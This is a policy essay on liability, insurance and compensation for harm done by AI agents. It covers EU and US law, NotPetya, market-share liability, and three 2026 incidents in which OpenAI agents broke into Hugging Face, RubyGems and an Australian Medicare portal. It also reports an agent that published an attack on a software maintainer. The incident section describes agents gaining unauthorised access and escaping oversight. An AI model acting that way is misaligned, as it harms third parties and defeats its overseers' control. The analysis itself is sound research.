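The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, encourages tracing without a registry. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products even if they were not careless. EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

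Article 8 lists who can be liable. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as a manufacturer, so the travel firm would count as one if it sold the booking agent under its own brand. The developer could also be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model caused the harm. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative can also be liable.

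A victim who cannot identify any of these parties within the EU can ask a distributor, such as an online shop that resells agents, to name one of them or its own supplier. If the distributor does not do so within one month, it is itself liable for the defective product. A similar rule covers some online marketplaces.

Each seller therefore has a reason to record where its products came from and to avoid suppliers that might disappear. These records lead back towards the manufacturer, and nobody has to record the names of ordinary users.

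However, the directive would not help the airline, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. A patient injured when a defective agent disrupted a hospital might have a claim, but the hospital would not. Claimants must also prove that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. An agent may not count as defective if it worked as designed while a criminal misused it.

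Businesses must fall back on national law, usually the law of negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Three accidents

The value of tracing beyond the organisation varies with who is running the agent and why.

| Accident | Who can be traced | Who can pay | Who could have prevented it |
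|---|---|---|---|
| A travel firm's booking agent breaks into an airline's system by mistake | The firm and, through it, the developer | The firm, its insurer and perhaps the developer | The firm, by limiting access; the developer, by better training and testing |
| A customer orders a hosted agent to attack a hospital | The hosting company; the customer only if the company has a real identity | The company, if it is liable; the customer probably cannot | The customer; the company, by screening and monitoring |
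| An individual runs an open model at home and it harms a stranger | Perhaps the individual, through an internet address or payment; often the model's developer | The individual can pay little; the developer may owe nothing | The individual; the developer, but only before releasing the model |

In the travel firm's case, tracing the agent to the firm seems enough. The airline gains nothing from knowing which traveller made the request, since the traveller could neither foresee the break-in nor pay for it. If an employee had set the task, the firm could find that person in its own records. Tracing the model to its developer would be more useful, since the developer may have had the best chance of preventing the failure.

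Tracing matters more in the hospital case. The hospital needs the hosting company's name to claim damages for careless supervision, and the police need the customer's name to stop the next attack. If the customer signed up with a stolen card, the company may be unable to give the police that name.

Legislation can also assign liability in unexpected ways. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes. The hospital's attacker would therefore be a deployer, and liable for intentional misuse. The hosting company would be liable if it had carelessly designed the system or supplied a defective one. But a company that licensed someone else's model and used it as intended would generally not be liable, even if it had monitored its agents badly. The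 bill would give the travel firm much less reason to supervise its agents than Kolt's rule would.

Yao describes a small example of harm by an individual's agent, which the maintainer of a software project reported in February 2026. After the maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write blog posts, given it few other instructions, and not reviewed the post before it appeared. The setup resembled OpenClaw, software that people use to run persistent personal agents.

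The operator could have prevented that harm by requiring the agent to get approval before each post. When the agent runs on a model downloaded to the operator's home computer, no company can impose that check. The developer cannot close the operator's account or correct the downloaded copy.

Making the model's developer liable would give victims a richer defendant and encourage more testing before release. But the individual running the agent may have removed the safeguards after release. The Future of Life Institute's template product liability bill would treat developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. The AI LEAD Act similarly excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by such an alteration. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

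These exceptions are reasonable for developers who cannot control what people do with their work. But if a stranger alters an open model and causes a disaster with it, the victims may be able to identify the developer but not collect damages from it. Without the exceptions, developers might stop releasing open models, including those that people use safely.

### Contracts that move the cost

Even after a victim has found the right companies, a contract between those companies can change which one bears the loss. A developer may cap what a customer can claim from it, and may require the customer to indemnify it against claims by others. The Future of Life Institute argues that the largest developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test or safeguard the models.

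Such terms bind the travel firm and the developer, but not the airline, which never agreed to them. The airline can still sue either company. The contract determines how the two companies then divide any damages between them.

Suppose a flaw in the model creates a 2% yearly chance of the $40m outage, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $200,000 a year. This would be worthwhile, because it would reduce expected harm by $400,000 a year. But if the airline sues only the travel firm, and the contract caps the firm's claim against the developer at $1m, the spending would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $10,000 a year. Most of the incentive to fix the model would fall on the travel firm, which cannot fix it.

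In principle, the firm could pay the developer to fix it. A large customer might manage to negotiate this, but a small travel firm probably has to accept the developer's standard terms. Some developers, including Anthropic, also give indemnities themselves.

An indemnity from the firm to the developer would make the problem worse in a $40m accident, because a developer sued by the airline could recover the full $40m from the firm. In a $10bn disaster, the firm could contribute only its $50m, or 0.5%. Indemnities from small customers therefore do little to protect developers against catastrophes unless those customers have large insurance policies.

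Contracts that shift liability sometimes improve safety. If outages usually happen because travel firms give their agents too much access, firms that must indemnify the developer have a reason to be more careful. Banning all such contracts would prevent the abuses but also remove that reason.

The institute's model bill for catastrophic harm would void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. This is more flexible because it leaves room for sensible bargains, but it would probably lead to lawsuits about what is reasonable. The EU directive stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

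Under the American bill, the deploying organisation can also be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. It may then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deploying organisation from the case if it asks, unless it is liable for its own misuse or alteration of the system.

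This gives a travel firm a good reason to avoid developers that are hard to find or close to bankruptcy. But it helps victims less when the firm can't pay either.

### Letting providers keep the names

As a compromise, the company that provides the agent could keep a record of its users' identities and reveal them only when a court or another legal authority requires it. The airline would see the firm's name or a pseudonym, and most users would stay anonymous to everyone except their provider.

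American courts already handle similar requests about anonymous posts online. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company seeking the names of anonymous critics must first try to notify them and produce evidence for its claims. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. A hospital attacked by an agent could follow the same steps to learn who sent the agent, and the police could have a faster procedure while an attack was under way.

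The provider's records might also protect innocent users. Yao wants courts to use interaction logs, which record what the user asked and what the agent did, as the main evidence of where things went wrong. A log could show that a customer asked for a cheap flight and that the agent then decided to hack the airline. With only a name, the court would know who had used the agent but not whether they had done anything wrong.

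Such logs can reveal much more than a name, since people may ask an agent to arrange medical treatment, pay debts or look for a divorce lawyer. Requiring a court order limits what the provider may hand over, but it does not stop a thief or a dishonest employee from taking the records. It also offers little protection in a country where the courts do what the government tells them.

South Korea's experience shows the risk of collecting identities on a large scale. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify users' real names before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of two sites run by one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year and found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. Agents can do far more damage than comments, so identifying their users might bring larger benefits,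 but a leak of agent logs would also do more harm.

The number of people affected depends on which activities require an identity check. If a provider has a million users and ten of them are criminals, checking everyone means holding 100,000 identities for each criminal. If only 20,000 users need the network-testing tool that the criminals want, checking only those users reduces the figure to 2,000. The other 980,000 could keep using agents that book flights or summarise documents without proving who they are.

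A legislature could extend Europe's distributor rule to users, so that a provider that could not identify the person who misused its agent would have to pay for the harm itself. Providers would then decide where identity checks are worthwhile. Suppose misuse of a service causes $20m of expected harm a year, and the provider cannot identify the users behind 80% of it. Checking identities for $5m a year reduces that share to 20%, which cuts the provider's expected bill from $16m to $4m. The $12m saving exceeds the cost of the checks, so the provider would run them. For a safer service with only $1m of expected misuse harm, the same checks would save $600,000, so the provider would let its users stay anonymous.

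This rule would work badly for victims if a provider could escape all liability by naming a criminal who cannot pay. Providers would still need a duty to supervise agents carefully, so that a hospital could claim compensation from a provider that had ignored obvious signs of an attack.

The compromise also depends on providers obeying the courts. Criminals could move to foreign services that keep no records, although banks and airlines could refuse agents from those services. Someone who runs an open model at home has no provider to record their name, and requiring hosted services to identify their users would give criminals another reason to switch to open models.

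## The case for compensation that does not depend on finding the operator

If an agent running on someone's home computer harms a stranger, nobody may ever identify its operator. The victim could still receive money, because some long-standing schemes pay victims regardless of who harmed them. Supporters of such schemes conclude that insurance does not require tracing. They add that even liability requires less tracing than advocates of agent IDs suppose, since courts have sometimes made a group of companies pay when nobody could tell which of them caused the harm.

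### What happened to Merck

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to at least 64 countries. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, put the total damage at about $10bn. The victims included Merck, an American drug company whose Ukrainian office used the program. According to New Jersey's Appellate Division in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end.

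Merck could claim on its insurance without finding the attackers. It had 26 first-party property policies against "all risks" of physical loss or damage, including damage to data and software. They provided up to $1.75bn of cover after a $150m deductible. Merck had to show only that it had suffered a loss of the kind the policies covered. The insurers then had to prove that an exclusion applied.

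A lawsuit against the attackers would have been far less useful. The American and British governments blamed Russia in 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but Merck had little prospect of collecting damages from the officers or the Russian state.

First-party insurance can also reduce harm by making victims more careful. Suppose an airline faces a 2% yearly chance of a $40m outage caused by other people's agents. A fair premium for full cover is $800,000 a year. If a backup booking system costs $200,000 a year and halves the loss, it takes $400,000 off the premium, so the airline has good reason to buy the system. The insurer can offer this discount without knowing whose agents might attack.

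### The dispute over the war exclusion

Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded that people working for Russia had very probably organised the attack. Merck disputed this, so its claim under "all risks" policies became partly an argument about who was behind the attack.

The courts avoided that argument. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack spread through commercial accounting software, whoever was behind it. Eight insurers, with just under $700m at stake, lost the appeal. They then took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court but settled confidentially six and a half years after the attack, before the court ruled, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion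 in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

Insurers have since rewritten their exclusions in ways that make attribution matter more. From March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks and set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). The broadest model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), excludes any loss from a state's cyber operation. The narrower *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025) excludes such losses only if the operation is part of a war or seriously harms a country's essential services, security or defence.

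Under the broad clause, a hospital attacked by an AI agent could claim if a criminal had sent the agent, but not if a foreign intelligence service had. The insurer has to prove that a state was responsible, so it would probably have to pay if nobody could trace the agent. Better tracing could therefore leave some victims without cover.

But the insurer does not need conclusive proof. Under the model clauses, both sides should consider "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. Simmons & Simmons, a law firm, warns that attribution can take time when a victim needs money urgently, and that courts have hardly tested the new wordings. It is also unclear how the clauses would apply to an agent that had escaped from a state laboratory, because the narrower clause defines a cyber operation as one carried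 out by a state, at its direction or under its control.

### Funds for victims of untraced drivers

Many victims have no insurance of their own, or too little. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by drivers who are uninsured or cannot be found. Its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* lists 14,712 new hit-and-run claims that year and 8,206 involving uninsured drivers. The bureau settled the claims of more than 34,000 victims in the two groups, for more than £400m.

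Motor insurers pay for the fund through a levy, which is £533.1m for 2026 according to the bureau's *Business Plan 2026*. That is about £13 for each of the 42 million policies in its database. Insured drivers therefore pay for the damage done by uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. In 2024 the bureau recovered £17.8m from uninsured drivers and its counterparts abroad, less than 5% of what it paid out.

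Paying when nobody can find the driver also invites fraud, because no other driver can dispute the claimant's story. *£4 million dishonest claim dismissed following MIB investigation* describes how the bureau used surveillance to defeat a claim from someone who had exaggerated their injuries. A fund for victims of untraced AI agents would also have to establish that an agent did the damage, rather than a human hacker or an ordinary software fault.

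A fund for untraced harm works best when little harm is untraced. The British levy is affordable because cars have number plates and most drivers are insured. Suppose that insured AI operators cause $900m of harm a year and untraced operators cause $100m. A levy to cover the untraced harm would add about 11% to the insured operators' claims costs. If the figures were reversed, insured operators would pay a $900m levy on top of $100m in claims, which would give them a strong reason to stop registering.

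Others have proposed no-fault funds for AI. In *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, Mackey suggests requiring those who deploy certain high-risk systems to buy insurance or contribute to a pooled fund, somewhat like New Zealand's accident compensation scheme. The fund would pay without proof of fault if the deploying organisation had followed approved practices. Checking this requires knowing which organisation deployed the system, so a fund for untraced agents would have to drop the condition.

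Another model is the US tax on every dose of vaccine, which *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) mentions as a possible precedent for AI. The tax funds compensation for people injured by vaccines, and legal presumptions make causation easier to prove. A small charge on each use of an agent could raise money in the same way, but careful and careless operators would pay the same rate.

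### Terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, standard American commercial policies covered terrorism, as Hemenway (2026) recalls in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Under the federal programme created the following year, insurers must offer this cover to businesses and the government shares the largest losses. The insurance pays for the damage even if nobody catches the attackers.

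The government contributes only after the Treasury has certified an act of terrorism and total insured losses have passed $200m. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $5bn in relevant premiums and $3bn in losses would bear the first $1bn and 20% of the other $2bn, for a total of $1.4bn, and the government would pay the remaining $1.6bn.

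The attacker's identity still matters to some extent. The original law covered only attacks on behalf of foreign interests, until Congress removed that condition in 2007. An attack must still be an attempt to coerce the population or influence the government, which rules out an accident caused by a careless travel firm's agent. If nobody knew who was running an agent, it might also be hard to prove an intent to coerce.

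Certification is uncertain. The Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, for example. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would tighten certification deadlines (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). By late September 2026, both chambers had approved seven-year extensions of the programme but disagreed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). A similar programme for AI would need its own definition of a covered event, preferably one based on damage rather than motive.

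### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

Courts can also impose liability despite some uncertainty about who did the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have lost against both, since neither was more likely than not to have fired the pellet. California's Supreme Court instead made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the other had caused it.

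Suppose an airline's logs show that the break-in came from one of two travel firms, and both had let unsupervised agents probe the airline's system. Under the *Summers* rule, each firm would owe the full $40m unless it could prove that its agent was not responsible, so both would have a reason to keep good records of what their agents did. But the rule applies only if both firms were careless. If only one had failed to supervise its agent, the airline could not use the rule to make the careful firm pay.

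*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a related problem where one company supplies the training data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. The victim may know all four but be unable to prove how much each contributed to the harm. The paper suggests following the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which makes each contributing company liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This would help a victim who had traced the agent to the deploying organisation but could not see inside the model.

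*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible defendants. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years nobody could say which one had made the pills her mother took. California's Supreme Court would not apply *Summers*, because the company responsible might not be among the few that Sindell had sued.

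The court created market-share liability instead. If a victim sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves it could not have made the pills in question. The court confirmed in 1988 that no company has to cover another's share.

### Could market shares work for AI models?

Suppose an unidentified agent causes the $40m outage, and the airline can show that the agent ran on a defective commercial model but not which one. Three developers have 40%, 25% and 15% of the market. Under *Sindell*, they would pay $16m, $10m and $6m, and the airline would recover $32m without identifying the responsible developer, the deploying organisation or the user.

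The main obstacle to market-share liability is that AI models are not interchangeable. DES pills followed the same formula, so a company that sold twice as many probably caused about twice as much harm. Two developers' models may have very different training and safeguards, and the more popular one may be safer. American courts have often refused to apply this kind of liability to products that differ in such ways. New York's highest court rejected it for handguns in 2001, partly because guns are not identical.

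When many organisations run copies of one model, the models are identical, but there is usually only one original developer, so the victim does not need market shares to identify it. Shares might help to divide liability between the organisations running the copies, but those organisations may supervise their agents very differently. *Sindell* looks most useful where several developers have built the same defective component into their products, such as a shared program that controls which systems an agent can enter.

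Market-share liability also gives developers less reason to improve their models than perfect tracing would. Suppose five developers have equal market shares and together cause $100m of untraced harm a year. One of them could spend $5m a year to halve its own part of the harm, from $20m to $10m. Total harm would fall to $90m, and the developer's fifth of the bill would fall from $20m to $18m. It would not spend $5m to save $2m. With perfect tracing, it would save the full $10m.

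None of this applies to a developer outside the market that the court considers. *Sindell* also excuses the victim only from proving who made the product, so the airline would still have to prove that the model was defective. That may be very difficult if investigators don't know which model it was.

### Geistfeld's warning about the cost of liability insurance

Many legal scholars want companies that sell AI to be strictly liable for the harm it does, because victims will struggle to prove carelessness or a defect inside an opaque system. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could make the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many of them already have first-party cover, such as health insurance. If the company's liability insurance pays for the same injuries, customers pay for the extra insurance through higher prices.

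Suppose that under a negligence rule, AI products cause $100m of injuries a year and victims can rarely prove negligence. First-party insurance covers the injuries and spends 20 cents on administration for every dollar of compensation, so the total cost is $120m. Strict liability reduces the injuries to $90m, but lawsuits and liability insurance cost a dollar for every dollar of compensation they deliver, so the total rises to $180m. Customers are safer but pay $60m more. Strict liability would have to reduce injuries to $60m for customers to break even.

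Geistfeld's argument is strongest when a product injures the people who buy it, and weaker for the airline, which may never have bought anything from the travel firm whose agent broke in. Without liability, the airline's own insurance would pay for the damage while the firm's customers enjoyed cheaper bookings. Geistfeld also accepts that strict liability is worthwhile if its safety benefits exceed the insurance costs it adds. Even slightly reducing the probability of a $10bn accident could be worth a great deal. Many victims would also have no insurance of their own for much of their loss.

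Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* instead proposes that manufacturers and deploying organisations pay for all physical injuries, regardless of fault. One reason is that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so a customer who switches to a more dangerous product gets no warning from a higher premium.

Geistfeld and Logue disagree mainly about how much strict liability would improve safety and how much it would add to insurance costs. There is little evidence on either effect for AI agents. But strict liability has neither effect when an operator is untraceable, because nobody can make the operator pay.

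### Why an untraced operator has no reason to take care

The objection to all these schemes is that they compensate victims without charging whoever caused the harm. If victims can never trace the operator in the earlier example, spending $30m on monitoring saves it no money, even if every victim's insurer pays in full.

Insurers could restore the operator's incentive to be careful through subrogation, by recovering from the operator what they have paid the victim. But they have to find the operator first, and the NotPetya case suggests that they may recover nothing even if they identify it convincingly. First-party insurance can therefore compensate victims without tracing, but insurers can't make careless operators pay for the harm unless those operators can be traced.

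The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *Business Plan 2026* addresses this problem by calling for a right to recover costs from manufacturers when a fault in a self-driving vehicle causes a crash, so that careful motorists do not pay for failures of technology. This right could make manufacturers more careful even if the vehicle had no insurance, as long as investigators could identify the vehicle and the fault.

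The bureau also tries to prevent uninsured driving. In 2024 it helped send about 962,000 letters to drivers suspected of being uninsured, and about 627,000 of them took action to correct their insurance status. Police made more than 45,000 enquiries to its helpline, and about a third led officers to seize a vehicle. Claims involving uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to about 9,000, though other changes may have contributed. This enforcement works because a police officer can look up a number plate before an accident happens.

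### What regulation can do beforehand

A regulator can require monitoring and inspect the operators it knows about without waiting for an accident or tracing its cause. If inspectors check a fifth of operators each year, a fine of more than $150m makes it cheaper to spend $30m on monitoring than to skip it. An operator with $2bn in assets could pay that fine but not the damages from a $10bn accident. This is why Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation favours regulation when injurers may escape suit or lack the money to pay.

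Regulation can limit the damage done even by unidentified operators, if it applies to the companies they depend on. A rule could require developers to restrict how many outside systems a hosted agent can reach. In the earlier example, that restriction cut the damage from $10bn to $4bn, and it would do so whoever was using the agent. Similar rules could require companies that rent out AI chips to stop suspicious activity.

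But regulators often know less than operators about which precautions are worth requiring and, like courts, cannot easily check how attentively staff monitor agents. Safety rules also let an operator that complies keep running agents that do more harm than good, as negligence law does. To prevent this, a regulator would have to charge for the remaining risk or forbid the activity.

Safety rules also do not compensate anyone. Mackey points out that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on preventing harm and does not settle who is responsible afterwards. A country could combine strict safety rules with a compensation fund. New Zealand has done much the same for personal injury since 1974, largely replacing lawsuits with public compensation and relying more on regulators and prosecutors to deter harmful conduct.

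That combination would still do little to influence someone running an open model at home, because officials would have to find that person before inspecting or fining them.

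## What the 2026 agent incidents show about tracing and payment

Insurance and compensation funds can help victims when nobody finds the operator, but in three incidents in 2026 investigators did find it. They linked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, flooded a software library called RubyGems and entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agents internally, so it was both developer and deployer, and there was no outside user to look for. It also kept logs and could afford to pay for the damage.

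Liability should work well in such conditions, but connecting the harm to OpenAI took between 9 and 123 days, and OpenAI has not announced a payment to any of the three victims.

| Victim | Harm | Attribution | Days from first harm | Who made the link, and how | What the victim received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, made public on 21 July | 9 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing credentials and other records | Access to OpenAI's models for defence and help with the investigation |
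| RubyGems | 11–12 May | 11 September | 123 | Outside researchers, from clues in public files | Nothing announced |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | 10 September | 83 | OpenAI, from a review of its own records | A warning, the offer of a briefing and later an apology |

### How OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. It had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack and had informed law enforcement. But it did not know which model the agents ran on or who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

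OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The attack had ended four days earlier, and neither company realised that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. OpenAI gives this account in its technical report of 26 August.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models on 21 July.

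Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI without help. But the two companies made the connection when they did because OpenAI investigated an internal alert and then asked about the credentials, steps that an operator that wanted to stay hidden would not have taken.

The case also shows a weakness in tracing agents through the companies that supply their computing power. During the attack, the agents worked partly through other people's accounts. An investigator who asked those services for the account holder's name would have found an uninvolved customer, and would still have needed the services' activity logs to trace the agents further.

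Some of those people may not have known that anything had happened. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four services during the incident, and said it would notify the owners of the services. One company, Modal Labs, said publicly that an agent had accessed its systems (Fortune, 2026), though OpenAI later reported Modal as saying that its platform was not compromised. The account holders could hardly claim for any loss until somebody told them about it.

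### The clues in the RubyGems packages

RubyGems distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to it, and its staff blocked new sign-ups for four days. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported a malicious attack aimed at RubyGems engineers. Security companies struggled to explain the motive, because the agents were collecting publicly available documents from British local governments.

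Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published the explanation four months later in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They had no access to OpenAI's logs and relied on the packages the agents had published. Hundreds of these had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. A detection tool classified a sample of the packages as entirely AI-written. The agents' tasks also closely resembled those of agents that had edited public wikis around the same time.

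OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary with the same title as the researchers' report, Willison (2026) finds this resemblance the most convincing evidence. That seems right, because anyone can put "oai" in a package name, including an attacker who wants to frame OpenAI.

OpenAI responded that the agents' tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 15 September, it was still looking into the researchers' findings (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Under strict liability, an operator would be liable for damage its agents caused even if their task was harmless.

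The researchers also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role. According to Willison, either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. If the first is true, logs alone do not make an operator's agents traceable, because someone also has to be able to search the logs for harm to outsiders.

### An email to a public inbox

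In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved both public and non-public files, as the Australian government later revealed (Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government did not discover the incident on its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or other personal information.

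Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not read the email until the next afternoon, then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

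OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

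A registry of agents would have done little to shorten most of this delay. Registries help a victim who has noticed damage and wants to know whose agent did it, but Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI's email. OpenAI itself apparently did not notice the incident for about eight weeks, and it then knew for four more weeks before telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, and a legal deadline for notifying victims could have shortened the second.

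### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Within days of announcing the attack, Hugging Face knew whom to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He instead asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100m of computing power for work on cybersecurity tools.

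Delangue wanted the computing power to go to developers and researchers generally, so it would not have been compensation in the usual sense. OpenAI's public statement on the incident lists more modest help for Hugging Face: access to OpenAI's models under a programme for trusted security teams, and cooperation on the investigation. The access was useful because safety filters on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack.

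Delangue said there had been no malicious intent, but a negligence claim would not have required it, and OpenAI's report contains some evidence of carelessness. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

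Hugging Face may have had commercial reasons for its restraint. OpenAI was one of its customers, and the known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or software, so its losses may have been mostly staff time, outside experts and rebuilding systems. Going to court is also expensive, which makes a moderate claim against a cooperative company unattractive.

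A lawsuit would also have depended on evidence that OpenAI controlled. The Record noted that the two companies' first descriptions of the attack differed, and the records Delangue requested would have helped show which was right. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on 26 August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. A court could have ordered OpenAI to disclose more.

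### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the attack when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. OpenAI's agents had not attacked LASST itself. The case appears to be the first public one that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

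LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. The alleged violations include knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using its data and introducing a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also relies on AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

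Section 502 lets a computer's owner sue for losses, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. Hugging Face could have made such a claim. LASST does not own the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to challenge unlawful business practices but does not provide damages.

LASST asked the court for an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing others to do so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that the law needs mechanisms that tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or company (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

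To get an injunction, LASST must first show that it was entitled to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that sued the insurer Aetna, but it counted only work done separately from the lawsuit.

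LASST must also prove what OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The missed warnings in May and June help that argument, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the warnings' significance at the time. Carelessness would be easier to prove than knowledge. The word "knowingly" could also weaken the injunction, because OpenAI might not violate it if another group of agents escaped without anyone noticing.

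OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". There does not appear to have been a ruling by early December.

### Other lawsuits that would not compensate the victims

Two more lawsuits followed in November. On 12 November, four non-profits, whose lawyers include LASST, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also seeks only an injunction. It lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to vote counts in Georgia that should have required payment. News reports cited in the complaint link the last two to Anthropic's models.

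California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court agrees, other developers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen a similar escape.

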